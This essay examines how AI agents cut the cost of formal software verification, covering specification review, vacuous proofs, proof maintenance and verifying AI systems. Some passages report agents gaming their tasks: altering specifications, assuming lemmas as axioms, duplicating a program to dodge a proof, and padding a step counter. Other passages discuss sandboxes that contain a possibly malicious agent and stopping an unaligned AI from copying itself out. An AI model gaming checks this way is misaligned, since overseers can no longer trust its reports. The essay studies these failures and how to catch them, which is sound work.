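cJSON shows how much this could matter. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years, or about 19,800 hours, on the two refinement proofs. If effort were proportional to lines of C, a program with 391 lines would take about 890 hours. If effort grew with the square of the length, it would take only 40. The second figure is surely too low, because the relation probably breaks down for such a small program, but the right answer may well be a few weeks of work. Compared with one or two days per entry point, this means that AI saved a factor of somewhere between 3 and 100. Even that range compares full correctness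 by hand with a no-crash theorem by AI.

The division of labor has also changed. Anthropic and Theorem didn't have to design the libraries, which other people had written years earlier, and the fuzz harnesses already existed. DeepMind's experts still had to formulate the theorems about Signal, which is closer to what the seL4 team did.

The October project is nevertheless stronger evidence of saved proof labor than the tests on seL4 and Iris lemmas. Most of the 239 binaries probably had no human proof to take lemmas from, so Claude also had to find the invariants. Finding invariants had been most of the work in seL4's first refinement.

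## The human work that remains in specifying, reviewing and maintaining

Agents now find invariants and write proofs for far less than people did, so the work they don't do matters more for the total cost. Suppose a share f of a project's labor becomes s times cheaper and the rest costs as much as before. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times cheaper. If proof writing takes 80 percent of the labor and becomes 100 times cheaper, the project becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8 times cheaper. Even free proofs would only raise that to 5. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

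Few people have measured how much of the labor goes into proofs. The Verus experts in Jain and colleagues' study spent 60 percent of their time on proof code, so automating all of it would reduce their total time by at most a factor of 2.5. But the tasks in that study were small, and proofs took a much larger share of the recorded labor on seL4.

### A kernel the size of seL4

The seL4 team spent about 11.5 person-years on specifications and the two refinement proofs. If a new team verified a similar kernel and could reuse all the tools, those 11.5 person-years would be the whole job.

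On a favorable assumption, people spend 0.6 person-years writing the specifications, as recorded for seL4, read the abstract specification once, and leave everything else to agents. Reading its 4,900 lines at 100 lines an hour takes about 49 hours, little enough to ignore here. A less favorable assumption is that a quarter of the work on the refinement proofs went into finding out what the specifications should require, which people would still have to do. That would leave them with about 3.35 person-years of work in total. The quarter is a guess, because nobody separately recorded the hours the team spent revising its specifications during the proofs.

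| What people still do | f | Saving if the rest is 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specifications once and read them once | 0.95 | 6.8-fold | 16-fold | 19-fold |
| Also revise them throughout the proof | 0.71 | 2.8-fold | 3.4-fold | 3.4-fold |

In the second row, better provers have almost nothing left to save once proof work is 100 times cheaper.

Some 2026 results support the favorable assumption. Kan and colleagues gave their agent finished lemma statements, and it proved all of them without help from a Rocq expert. Claude also found the invariants for 239 compiled programs. But the agents didn't have to write the specifications in either case. When they do, the evidence fits the second row better.

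### Reviewing what an agent has specified

Swamy's collection of textbook algorithms includes Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. The agents' first version came with a valid proof, but it established only that the distance from the starting point to itself is at most zero.

Swamy asked for a stronger specification. One later version required each computed distance to be no greater than the true shortest distance, which a program could satisfy by answering zero everywhere. Another version contained a loop that tested the finished distances and reported whether they passed. The algorithm has no such step, and Swamy suspects that the agent took it from a different algorithm in the same chapter. Swamy caught the mistake, which several rounds of review by other agents had missed. When Swamy asked for proofs about running time,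 some early versions added one large number to the step counter at the end instead of counting steps.

The final version requires every computed distance to equal the shortest distance. To rely on it, a reader also has to check how the agents defined a path, its length and the shortest distance. Further lemmas help by showing that no valid path is shorter and that a path of the stated length exists.

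Swamy gave feedback on the specification of Dijkstra's algorithm about a dozen times. If each round took 15 minutes and all 52 algorithms needed as many rounds, the feedback alone would take 156 hours, or about four working weeks. This estimate could be too high because Dijkstra's algorithm may have needed more attention than most, but the full review of the collection is also unfinished. Swamy thinks it might have been better to settle the specifications before letting the agents write code and proofs.

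### How a valid proof can mislead

A theorem of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is impossible, whatever Q is. For example, "every request gets an answer" holds in any model of a system where nobody can send a request. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the study of such vacuous results to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues on model checking, a way of verifying systems by exploring their possible states.

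*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of an AI system producing such a theorem. The system received the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It wrote the claim in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

Software can catch some of these cases. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. The team added this check after a review of one proof exposed contradictory assumptions about the zeros of a function. The statement had already passed a comparison with the original mathematics. The check can't detect a theorem that is merely too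 weak, like the first one about Dijkstra's algorithm.

A proof can also be about the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to model etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude's model passed every check, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, stored the votes a machine received in a set, which kept outdated votes that the real code overwrites. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored near 100 percent for syntax and around 46 percent for agreement with the code.

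Several methods can narrow this gap. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, use conventional tools to translate Rust code into Lean and leave only the proofs to AI. A team can then fix an error in a translation rule once for every program. A team can also run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, first proved properties of a model of its rules for account balances, and later proved that the C++ function matches the model. The modeling alone exposed a design error before anyone had written the code.

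Agents also cause problems by changing the task they were given. Spiwack's agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. Once it duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. A tool can search for new axioms, but a changed lemma is easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place where any change is easy to see. *AxDafny* (2026), a project on writing verified programs with agents, goes further by fixing the specifications in advance, so a solution may add helper definitions but may not change what it has to prove.

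### The 99 percent in *Verified but Vacuous*

In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured how far a verifier's approval of AI-written programs can fall short of a useful guarantee. They checked whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program's postconditions refer to the specification, and whether the specification describes what the user wanted.

For the first two questions, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three collections of short coding exercises.

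They then ran a simple test on every program that Dafny accepted. A program passes if it has at least one postcondition that mentions a function or predicate defined in the specification. Suppose the specification correctly defines the largest number in a list, but the program's method has no postcondition. Dafny then doesn't check the method's result against the definition, so the method can return any number.

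| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 99.1 percent is therefore the share of programs for the HumanEval exercises that Dafny accepted, 1,625 of 1,640. Dafny did prove some properties of these programs, such as that they terminate, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had no claim about their results to prove.

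The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example has a method without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore aim their criticism at the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, not at the 2025 system itself.

The test behind the 1.9 percent figure only looks for names. It rejects a good postcondition such as "the result is twice x" if the programmer wrote it out directly, and it accepts a named predicate that is always true. The share of programs with a meaningful postcondition could be anywhere from zero to 5.3 percent. Even so, 92.6 percent of all the programs generated for HumanEval passed its basic tests. The figures come from one model, one prompt and short exercises, so they don't show how common vacuous proofs are in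 large projects where people settled on the theorem beforehand.

The result on the third question matters more for the labor cost of specifying. Vempaty and colleagues tested that question on VCG, Emergence AI's own system, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. VCG produced 1,080 fully verified Rust programs for one set of exercises and 1,545 for another. Hidden tests failed 11.5 percent of the programs in the first set and 14.8 percent in the second. These failures could come from bad specifications, errors in the translation to Rust, or errors in the test software.

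They also directly tested the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that VCG had verified and that passed the tests. They turned each postcondition into an executable check, ran it on correct and incorrect outputs, and checked the preconditions as well. Only 535 programs, or 40.7 percent, passed every check, so the specification was usually wrong or incomplete even when the code appeared to be right. These were competition problems with detailed English descriptions, which many software teams don't have.

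### Has the bottleneck moved to specifications?

Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services. They wrote their post after Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that Claude had formalized a software kit and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct, and that specifications, models and the choice of assumptions become the bottleneck as proofs take less work.

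One example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations count as a single step. A prover can't make those choices, because each combination gives a different theorem.

The seL4 team's records show that much of the work on the specifications happened during the proofs, so they don't support the claim that seL4 took years of expert specification work before any proof mattered. This makes specification work harder to plan, since people discovered many of the errors only by trying to prove something.

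Keles points out that anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program and watching it fail, but a claim about every possible input can be trusted only as far as the definitions, the model and the prover behind it. Readers used to trust projects like seL4 and CompCert partly because experts had reviewed them and other researchers had built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the number of reviewers hasn't grown nearly as much. Keles would therefore always name the property that was proved instead of calling software verified. Keles also doubts that a single notion of correctness exists for user interfaces.

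Some properties, however, need hardly any new specification. Anthropic and Theorem took their properties from existing fuzz tests and wrote the models of the processor and operating system once for all 239 programs. In the formula, f is then close to 1 for each additional program, apart from setup and bug fixes. Keles praises the approach for reducing what people must trust but points out that the remaining models still need checking. The approach also leaves most questions about what a program should do unanswered.

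Published standards can fill part of that gap. OpenNET reports that Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's zlib code uses RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. F*'s developers have used agents to build a verified implementation of the web security protocol TLS 1.3, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. It can exchange data with OpenSSL, which is good evidence that the specification matches how the protocol works in practice. The Everest team never finished its proof of the TLS handshake, but that proof was also meant to cover cryptographic security, so the two projects may not be comparable. Someone still has to translate a standard from English into mathematics, but many programs can then use the same translation.

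AI can also draft specifications and help test them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on writing specifications and proof annotations for 110 Dafny programs. They succeeded on 98.2 percent, in two attempts on average, and test cases exposed every faulty specification. This depended on good tests, including some with incorrect results that the specification must reject. The models also started from finished programs of moderate complexity.

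People can run similar tests inside a proof assistant. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* suggests auditing a list-reversal function by proving that it turns [1; 2; 3] into [3; 2; 1]. A reviewer can judge a concrete case like this much faster than a general definition. *VerusEval* (2026) compares an AI-written specification with a trusted one by trying to prove that each implies the other. This comparison covers all inputs, but a new program usually has no trusted specification.

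AI reviewers are less reliable. When one checked the 250 specifications in AxDafny's collection of programming problems, it flagged 14 as not matching the original task, and the team revised them. This doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Three such reviewers would together miss under 2 percent if their misses were independent. Swamy's experience suggests the misses aren't independent, since several rounds of AI review overlooked the same odd loop.

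The bottleneck claim therefore seems right for new software with no standard, predecessor or simple safety property to base a specification on, but it is weaker elsewhere. Nobody on either side has published the hours people spent on specification and on proof in the same AI-assisted project, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Repairing proofs after the program changes

Specifications and proofs both need work again when a program changes. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes one such repair in unusual detail. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds memory another program no longer uses. It groups objects by age and collects the youngest groups most often.

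The original proof assumed that objects never change after creation, so an old object could never point to a younger one. The collector doesn't search the old objects when it cleans up the young ones, so if an old object did point to a young one, the collector might discard something still in use. To support objects that change, the developers added a list of every place where an old object points to a younger one.

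The old invariant, that no such pointers exist, was now false. OpenAI's Codex agent proposed replacing it with the invariant that every such pointer is on the list, and wrote the first formal definition. Wang decided that this was the right invariant. The agent then repaired the proofs that depended on it, and Rocq accepted the main theorem on April 29, 2026, a week after the agent had started.

Two days later, Wang checked whether the specification of the C code justified the theorem's assumptions and found that it still contained the old condition. The proof about the C code therefore covered only programs that never create a pointer from an old object to a younger one, although the new feature was meant to handle such pointers. The condition was left over from the original proof, so neither Codex nor Rocq had caused the problem. Only someone who asked whether the assumptions still made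 sense could find it.

Codex was active for 59.3 hours in total and received 415 prompts from people. By Wang's daily figures, 134 of those prompts (about a third) and 14.2 of those hours (about a quarter) came after the day Rocq accepted the theorem, and were spent on auditing, cleanup and integration.

The working sessions spanned 106.5 hours, so even constant supervision would have taken less than three working weeks. Wang doesn't estimate how long the repair would have taken by hand. People had been working on the new feature since November 2024.

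Many repairs are much simpler. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested what happens to proofs when someone reorganizes a program. A fixed rule that changed one name in the proof repaired 109 of 139 eligible failures without AI, and the median repair changed two tokens on one line. AI-written proofs also held up better than the reference proofs. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, they survived 43.0 percent of the changes, compared with 10.8 percent. The proofs were short, so this result may not apply to a kernel, but it counts against the idea that AI-written proofs are always more fragile.

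Agents can handle larger changes too. F*'s developers report one that took 253 commits and touched hundreds of files. Experts had written precise interfaces beforehand, so the proof checker could confirm the result was correct. People measured the speed of the generated C code separately. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes compiler bugs and updates the correctness proofs at the same time. Spiwack was skeptical of having agents write whole programs but found them effective at carrying a small change through many proofs.

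These results suggest that AI can reduce the labor of yearly upkeep as well as that of the first proof. In the earlier example, seL4's upkeep takes 2 person-years a year and AI cuts the labor for the first proof by nine-tenths. Halving the upkeep as well would raise the ten-year labor saving from 46 to 70 percent.

### Very long proofs

Even if nobody reads a proof, its length affects the cost of maintaining it. According to Anthropic's account of Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a complete check takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, or about 560 core-hours. That is acceptable for a finished theorem but would be a nuisance for a program that changes every day, unless the tools could recheck only the affected parts.

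Upgrading Lean from version 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26 percent of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 files (19 percent) needed individual repair, even though the mathematics had not changed. At ten minutes of human work per file, those repairs would take about 945 hours, or half a person-year. Agents can presumably do most of this work, but running them would cost money at each upgrade.

Much of the proof's length is unnecessary. The agents worked on each theorem separately, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Claude said the proof was not readable as mathematics, partly because the team had removed the agents' notes before publishing it.

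Spiwack ran into the same problem on a much smaller scale. The agent produced a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that Spiwack no longer understood. When a proof took a long time, Spiwack couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organized, and so couldn't write a tool to speed it up. Someone writing proofs by hand notices bad organization because it makes the next proof harder, but when an agent writes them, the only sign is a larger bill.

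### Who reviews the trusted base

For the Fermat proof, most of this review was automatic. One of the two independent checkers also confirmed that the final theorem matched a short reference statement and used only Lean's standard axioms.

Someone has to read the whole trusted base of verified software, which for AlphaProof Code is about 26,000 lines. Shared components help, because an error that one team finds in a processor model can be fixed for everyone. But the only people who read a particular program's specification may be those who commissioned it, and they have an interest in finding nothing wrong.

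Outsiders sometimes do the review after release. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) examined libcrux, a cryptographic library that its maker, Cryspen, had advertised as formally verified. The reviewers submitted four sets of corrections in two days and later found a flaw that an attacker could use to disrupt the library's decryption code. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest. That requires knowing which parts the proofs cover, and Cryspen began rewriting its documentation to make this clearer.

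## Whether safety-critical AI systems can be verified at these prices

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving AI systems safe in much the same sense as the seL4 team proved its kernel correct. The approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, and a safety specification, which states what the system must or must not bring about. A verifier then produces a proof, or a comparable assurance such as a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

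Ordinary software verification follows the same pattern, but the world it models is very small. In the proofs about 123 open-source libraries, that world was a RISC-V processor running Linux, the specification required a normal exit, and the verifier was Rocq.

The size of the world matters because a proof is only as good as the model behind it. Let p be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the world model and the specification are right, and let q be the probability that one of them is wrong in a way that matters. Then

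actual risk ≤ p + q

Suppose a proof lowers the chance that a system violates its specification to one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the specification or the proof's assumptions are wrong. The actual risk could still be about 1 percent. AI agents have made it much cheaper to lower the first probability. How much that helps depends on the second, which differs greatly between the software around a model, the neural network, and the network's effects in the world.

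### Software and hardware around a model

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, software called an inference server runs the model and returns the answer, usually for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Keystone, a new project at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland that aims to verify inference servers. A flaw in one could let an attacker shut down a service that many organizations depend on, or expose one customer's data to another who shares the same GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models.

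A server that runs a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a short specification, which is unusual for a large program. The transformer computes the next token as a fixed mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens, and the team has to prove that a fast server refines that function.

The optimizations are the hard part to verify. With prefix caching, a server that receives two requests with the same opening text reuses intermediate results from the first. With continuous batching, it adds a new request to a running group as soon as another finishes. The proof has to show that neither optimization changes anyone's answer. This requires invariants that specify which stored results belong to which text, and agents have become good at finding invariants.

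The specification must still settle how to handle rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order can change the answer. With standard 64-bit numbers, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the group of requests changes, so the specification must either fix the order, which may slow the system down, or allow a margin of error. Functional correctness doesn't cover timing. If the system answers faster when it has cached the opening of a prompt, a customer could find out that someone else recently sent the same text. HACL*'s developers needed a separate property, secret independence, to rule out a similar leak.

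Even a complete proof would hold for any weights, so a verified server would run a dangerous model as faithfully as a harmless one.

Verified software can still limit what a dangerous model does by confining it. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that Theorem and Anthropic proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on xv6. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the computer. A proof of isolation doesn't require analyzing the agent's neural network because, like the seL4 proof, it can treat whatever runs inside as an arbitrary, possibly malicious program.

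The evidence from verified software applies best to this kind of component. Any company training large models could afford what Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent on verifying xv6, and attackers failed to get past seL4 on the Boeing helicopter, which suggests that such isolation can work in practice. However, the proof covers only the channels in the model of the machine, so an agent with permission to send email can still deceive the person who reads it.

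Experts surveyed before the autumn results considered this work important but expensive. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), small groups of experts rated tasks on a scale from −10 to 100. Provably preventing specific actions by an unaligned AI, such as copying itself out of a company's computers, scored 35.20 for importance, and better sharing of information about incidents scored 37.89. But the proofs scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.08 for information sharing. That gap might be smaller today if the experts had the old price of proofs in mind.

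Most of a model's arithmetic runs in GPU kernels, which are small programs that thousands of threads execute at once and are unrelated to operating-system kernels. A common bug is the data race, in which two threads access the same memory location without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. Suppose each thread i writes a new value to a[i] and reads a[i + 1]. Thread 3 may then read a[4] before or after thread 4 changes it, so the result depends on timing. Donaldson and colleagues built GPUVerify to prove automatically that a kernel has no data races. They chose this one property to avoid writing proofs by hand, but they still had to deal with fragile SMT solvers.

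According to Fonseca, the startup SF-Tensor is using Lean to formalize PTX, an instruction language for NVIDIA's GPUs. Agents could use this formalization to prove that a GPU kernel computes the right result, which is a stronger property than the absence of races. Users would still have to trust the chip and the closed NVIDIA tool that translates PTX into the chip's actual instructions.

Chip designers have used automatic proofs for longer. Their equivalence checkers compare a circuit design with a program that describes what it should compute, and companies trust the answers enough to approve designs. Donaldson and colleagues tested major commercial checkers on complicated designs that they knew to be equivalent to trivial ones. Some checkers wrongly reported a difference, and the researchers could often then make the checker "prove" that the design computes the wrong value. The vendors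 have fixed these bugs, but they show why a small independent proof checker would be valuable for chips too.

Harmonic, another company, announced in late October 2026 that its agent Aristotle can verify software and hardware at scale. Fonseca's example is a C library for arithmetic on large numbers, where Aristotle fixed bugs and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. This is good evidence for the claim about software but only indirect evidence for the claim about hardware.

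Upkeep may cost more for AI infrastructure than for a kernel, because companies keep changing the infrastructure. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services whose proofs about authorization software became so sensitive to small edits that the proofs delayed deployments. He expects agents to take over much of the proof repair. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that would avoid most of this work by keeping the software fixed. The design protects model weights by dividing the data center into separate areas joined by one-way links and formally verified protocols. Its fixed software and limited connectivity make it unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

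Current funding suggests that production-ready components are still expensive. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Keystone. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team in this program, very roughly $3.3 million to $4.6 million. By comparison, the seL4 kernel cost about $3.1 million at the 2014 rate. However, these teams must also work toward adoption and build components that withstand attacks by a professional testing partner. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also calls for them to attempt proofs that would be infeasible without AI, so they may get much more proof for a similar budget.

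Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, forecasts that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips will be verified. CompCert showed long ago that verifying a compiler is feasible. Linux is much harder. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts it at about 40 million lines, or 4,000 times as many as seL4. If a kernel like seL4 takes 8 person-years, Linux would take 32,000 if labor grows in proportion to the code, and 128 million if it grows with the square. A thousandfold saving from AI would reduce these figures to 32 and 128,000 person-years.

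Irving's forecast is therefore plausible for properties that can be proved separately for each part, such as memory safety in individual drivers. It is plausible for full correctness only if someone finds interfaces that keep the parts of Linux from depending on one another. A typical machine uses only a fraction of the 40 million lines, because much of Linux consists of drivers for devices the machine doesn't have.

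### The neural network itself

Programmers write each line of a kernel for a purpose, and they can usually explain it. A network's weights are numbers that come out of training, so no specification comes with them. Researchers therefore began with properties that almost any network should have. The best known is robustness, which means that a small change to the input doesn't change the answer. If a network classifies the image x₀ as a stop sign, robustness with margin ε means

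for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, the network classifies x as a stop sign

Here xᵢ is the brightness of the i-th pixel. Even a tiny margin allows too many images to test one by one, so verification tools use bound propagation, which sends ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

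h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The network's answer is "stop" if y is positive. For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 2, so the answer is "stop". The table shows the ranges for two margins.

| Quantity | Range if ε = 0.4 | Range if ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x₂ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
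| h₁ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| h₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 2.2 |
| y | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

With a margin of 0.4, y is always at least 0.4, which proves robustness. With a margin of 0.6, the tool computes a lower bound of −0.4 for y. Because this bound is negative, the tool can't prove robustness, even though the property still holds. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.4, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2.6, and x₁ can't have both values at once.

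A better tool keeps the formulas and splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, y is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. In both cases y is positive, which completes the proof.

The tool had to split because x₁ − x₂ could be negative or positive. Each neuron like this can double the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Good tools avoid most of the splits, but in general the problem remains exponentially hard.

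No person writes any part of such a proof, so AI agents can save little proof-writing labor. Donaldson similarly argues that in automatic verification in general, AI can tune solvers and help invent better algorithms, but it can't reduce the number of possible states of a system.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verification tools since 2020. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with case splits, won every year from 2021 to 2025. One of the largest networks in the competition's test problems, the image classifier VGG-16, has about 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many.

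Some small networks also have a useful specification. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, uses networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Engineers can require, for example, that a network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so they can write this requirement as a short formula.

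There is no comparable formula for harmful text from a language model. Someone could train a second network to recognize harmful answers and try to prove that the first never produces an answer the second would flag, but the theorem would then depend on the second network's classifications. Robustness doesn't solve the problem either, because a robust network that gives a dangerous answer to one question will give the same kind of answer to similar questions.

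Checking every input is also hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A practical proof has to exploit some regularity in how the network works.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can test them all. Twenty numbers would give about 10³⁶, too many to test. But the transformers mostly work by attending to larger numbers and copying them to the output, so a proof that establishes this mechanism can cover many inputs at once.

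The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network and tended to guarantee less accuracy. The researchers had to count whatever they couldn't explain as a worst-case error, and these errors added up. AI agents could help design such strategies, which took skilled human work. But a frontier model has many more parts that nobody can explain, and a general assistant has no specification as exact as "pick the largest number."

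Networks that control machines are a more promising target. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. An ordinary proof that the network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, so Ammann suggests neural certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number that falls at each step. If a controller halves the error x at each step, for example, the function V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that the error approaches zero without anyone following it step by step. For a complicated system, AI can train a second network to act as V, and a checker confirms that V always falls. Better AI makes V easier to find, but the check still gets harder as the networks grow, and it requires equations for how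 the grid responds.

### Specifying harm and modeling the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that such equations don't exist for the AI threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, and the physical world may behave differently from the symbols that describe it. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing. By the estimates he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20 percent of the risk. Perfect software would then cut the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

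Dickson's second objection concerns complexity. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses proving that a machine for making DNA has only a small risk of harmful use. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation would be even harder to model, since nobody knows in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it. Even a genuine photo can mislead people out of context.

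A model also needs data about its starting conditions. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals ask narrower questions. A DNA synthesizer, for example, could come with a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens. Suppose the specification is that the machine never produces a sequence containing any fragment from a fixed list. This specification concerns strings of letters, and proving that the machine's software meets it would probably be cheap at current prices. Narrowing the question makes the proof feasible, but it leaves other safeguards to deal with pathogens missing from the list and with customers who order short harmless pieces and join them in a laboratory.

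Dickson also portrays the advocates as promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's program, replied that the specification can itself contain a probability, so the aim is to keep the risk below a stated bound. This answers the charge of promising perfection but not the objection about models, because the bound also comes from a model, and an error in that model counts toward q.

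### Models that err on the safe side

A model doesn't have to be exact to support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overapproximate where feasible, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 meters per second and its brakes slow it by somewhere between 4 and 9 meters per second every second. The stopping distance is

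d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. This gives 22 meters with the best brakes and 50 with the worst. Ignoring reaction time, a car that always keeps 50 meters of clear road ahead can stop in time, and nobody needs to know exactly how good its brakes are.

On ice, though, the deceleration may be only 1 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes 200 meters. A guarantee based on a model that leaves out ice is false. If the model includes ice, the car must keep a 200-meter gap at this speed in all weather, which is safe but impractical. The model becomes more trustworthy as it covers more hazards, but the added restrictions make the car less useful.

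The dispute that followed centers on this trade-off. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach against Dickson and another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds. One commenter on the reply calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. The commenter likes the idea of monitoring a running system, but considers it pointless for anyone who believes there is already a guarantee.

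The point about monitoring seems wrong. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so Ammann includes a monitor to check whether observations still fit the model. In the example, the car could measure how well its tires grip, keep 50 meters on dry roads, and slow down when the measurements fall outside the model. Someone then has to prove that the car detects the ice early enough, but that is a smaller problem than driving safely on ice at full speed.

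The broader doubt is harder to answer when people are part of the system. Another commenter on the same reply asks how anyone could overapproximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The limits of brakes can be measured, but nobody has comparable limits for what a persuasive message might lead someone to do. A model that allowed for any reaction would rule out almost every message.

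### Letting AI build the models

AI might help build world models, as it already helps write ordinary specifications. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a predictive model while also building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It cites methods that measure the error between the two.

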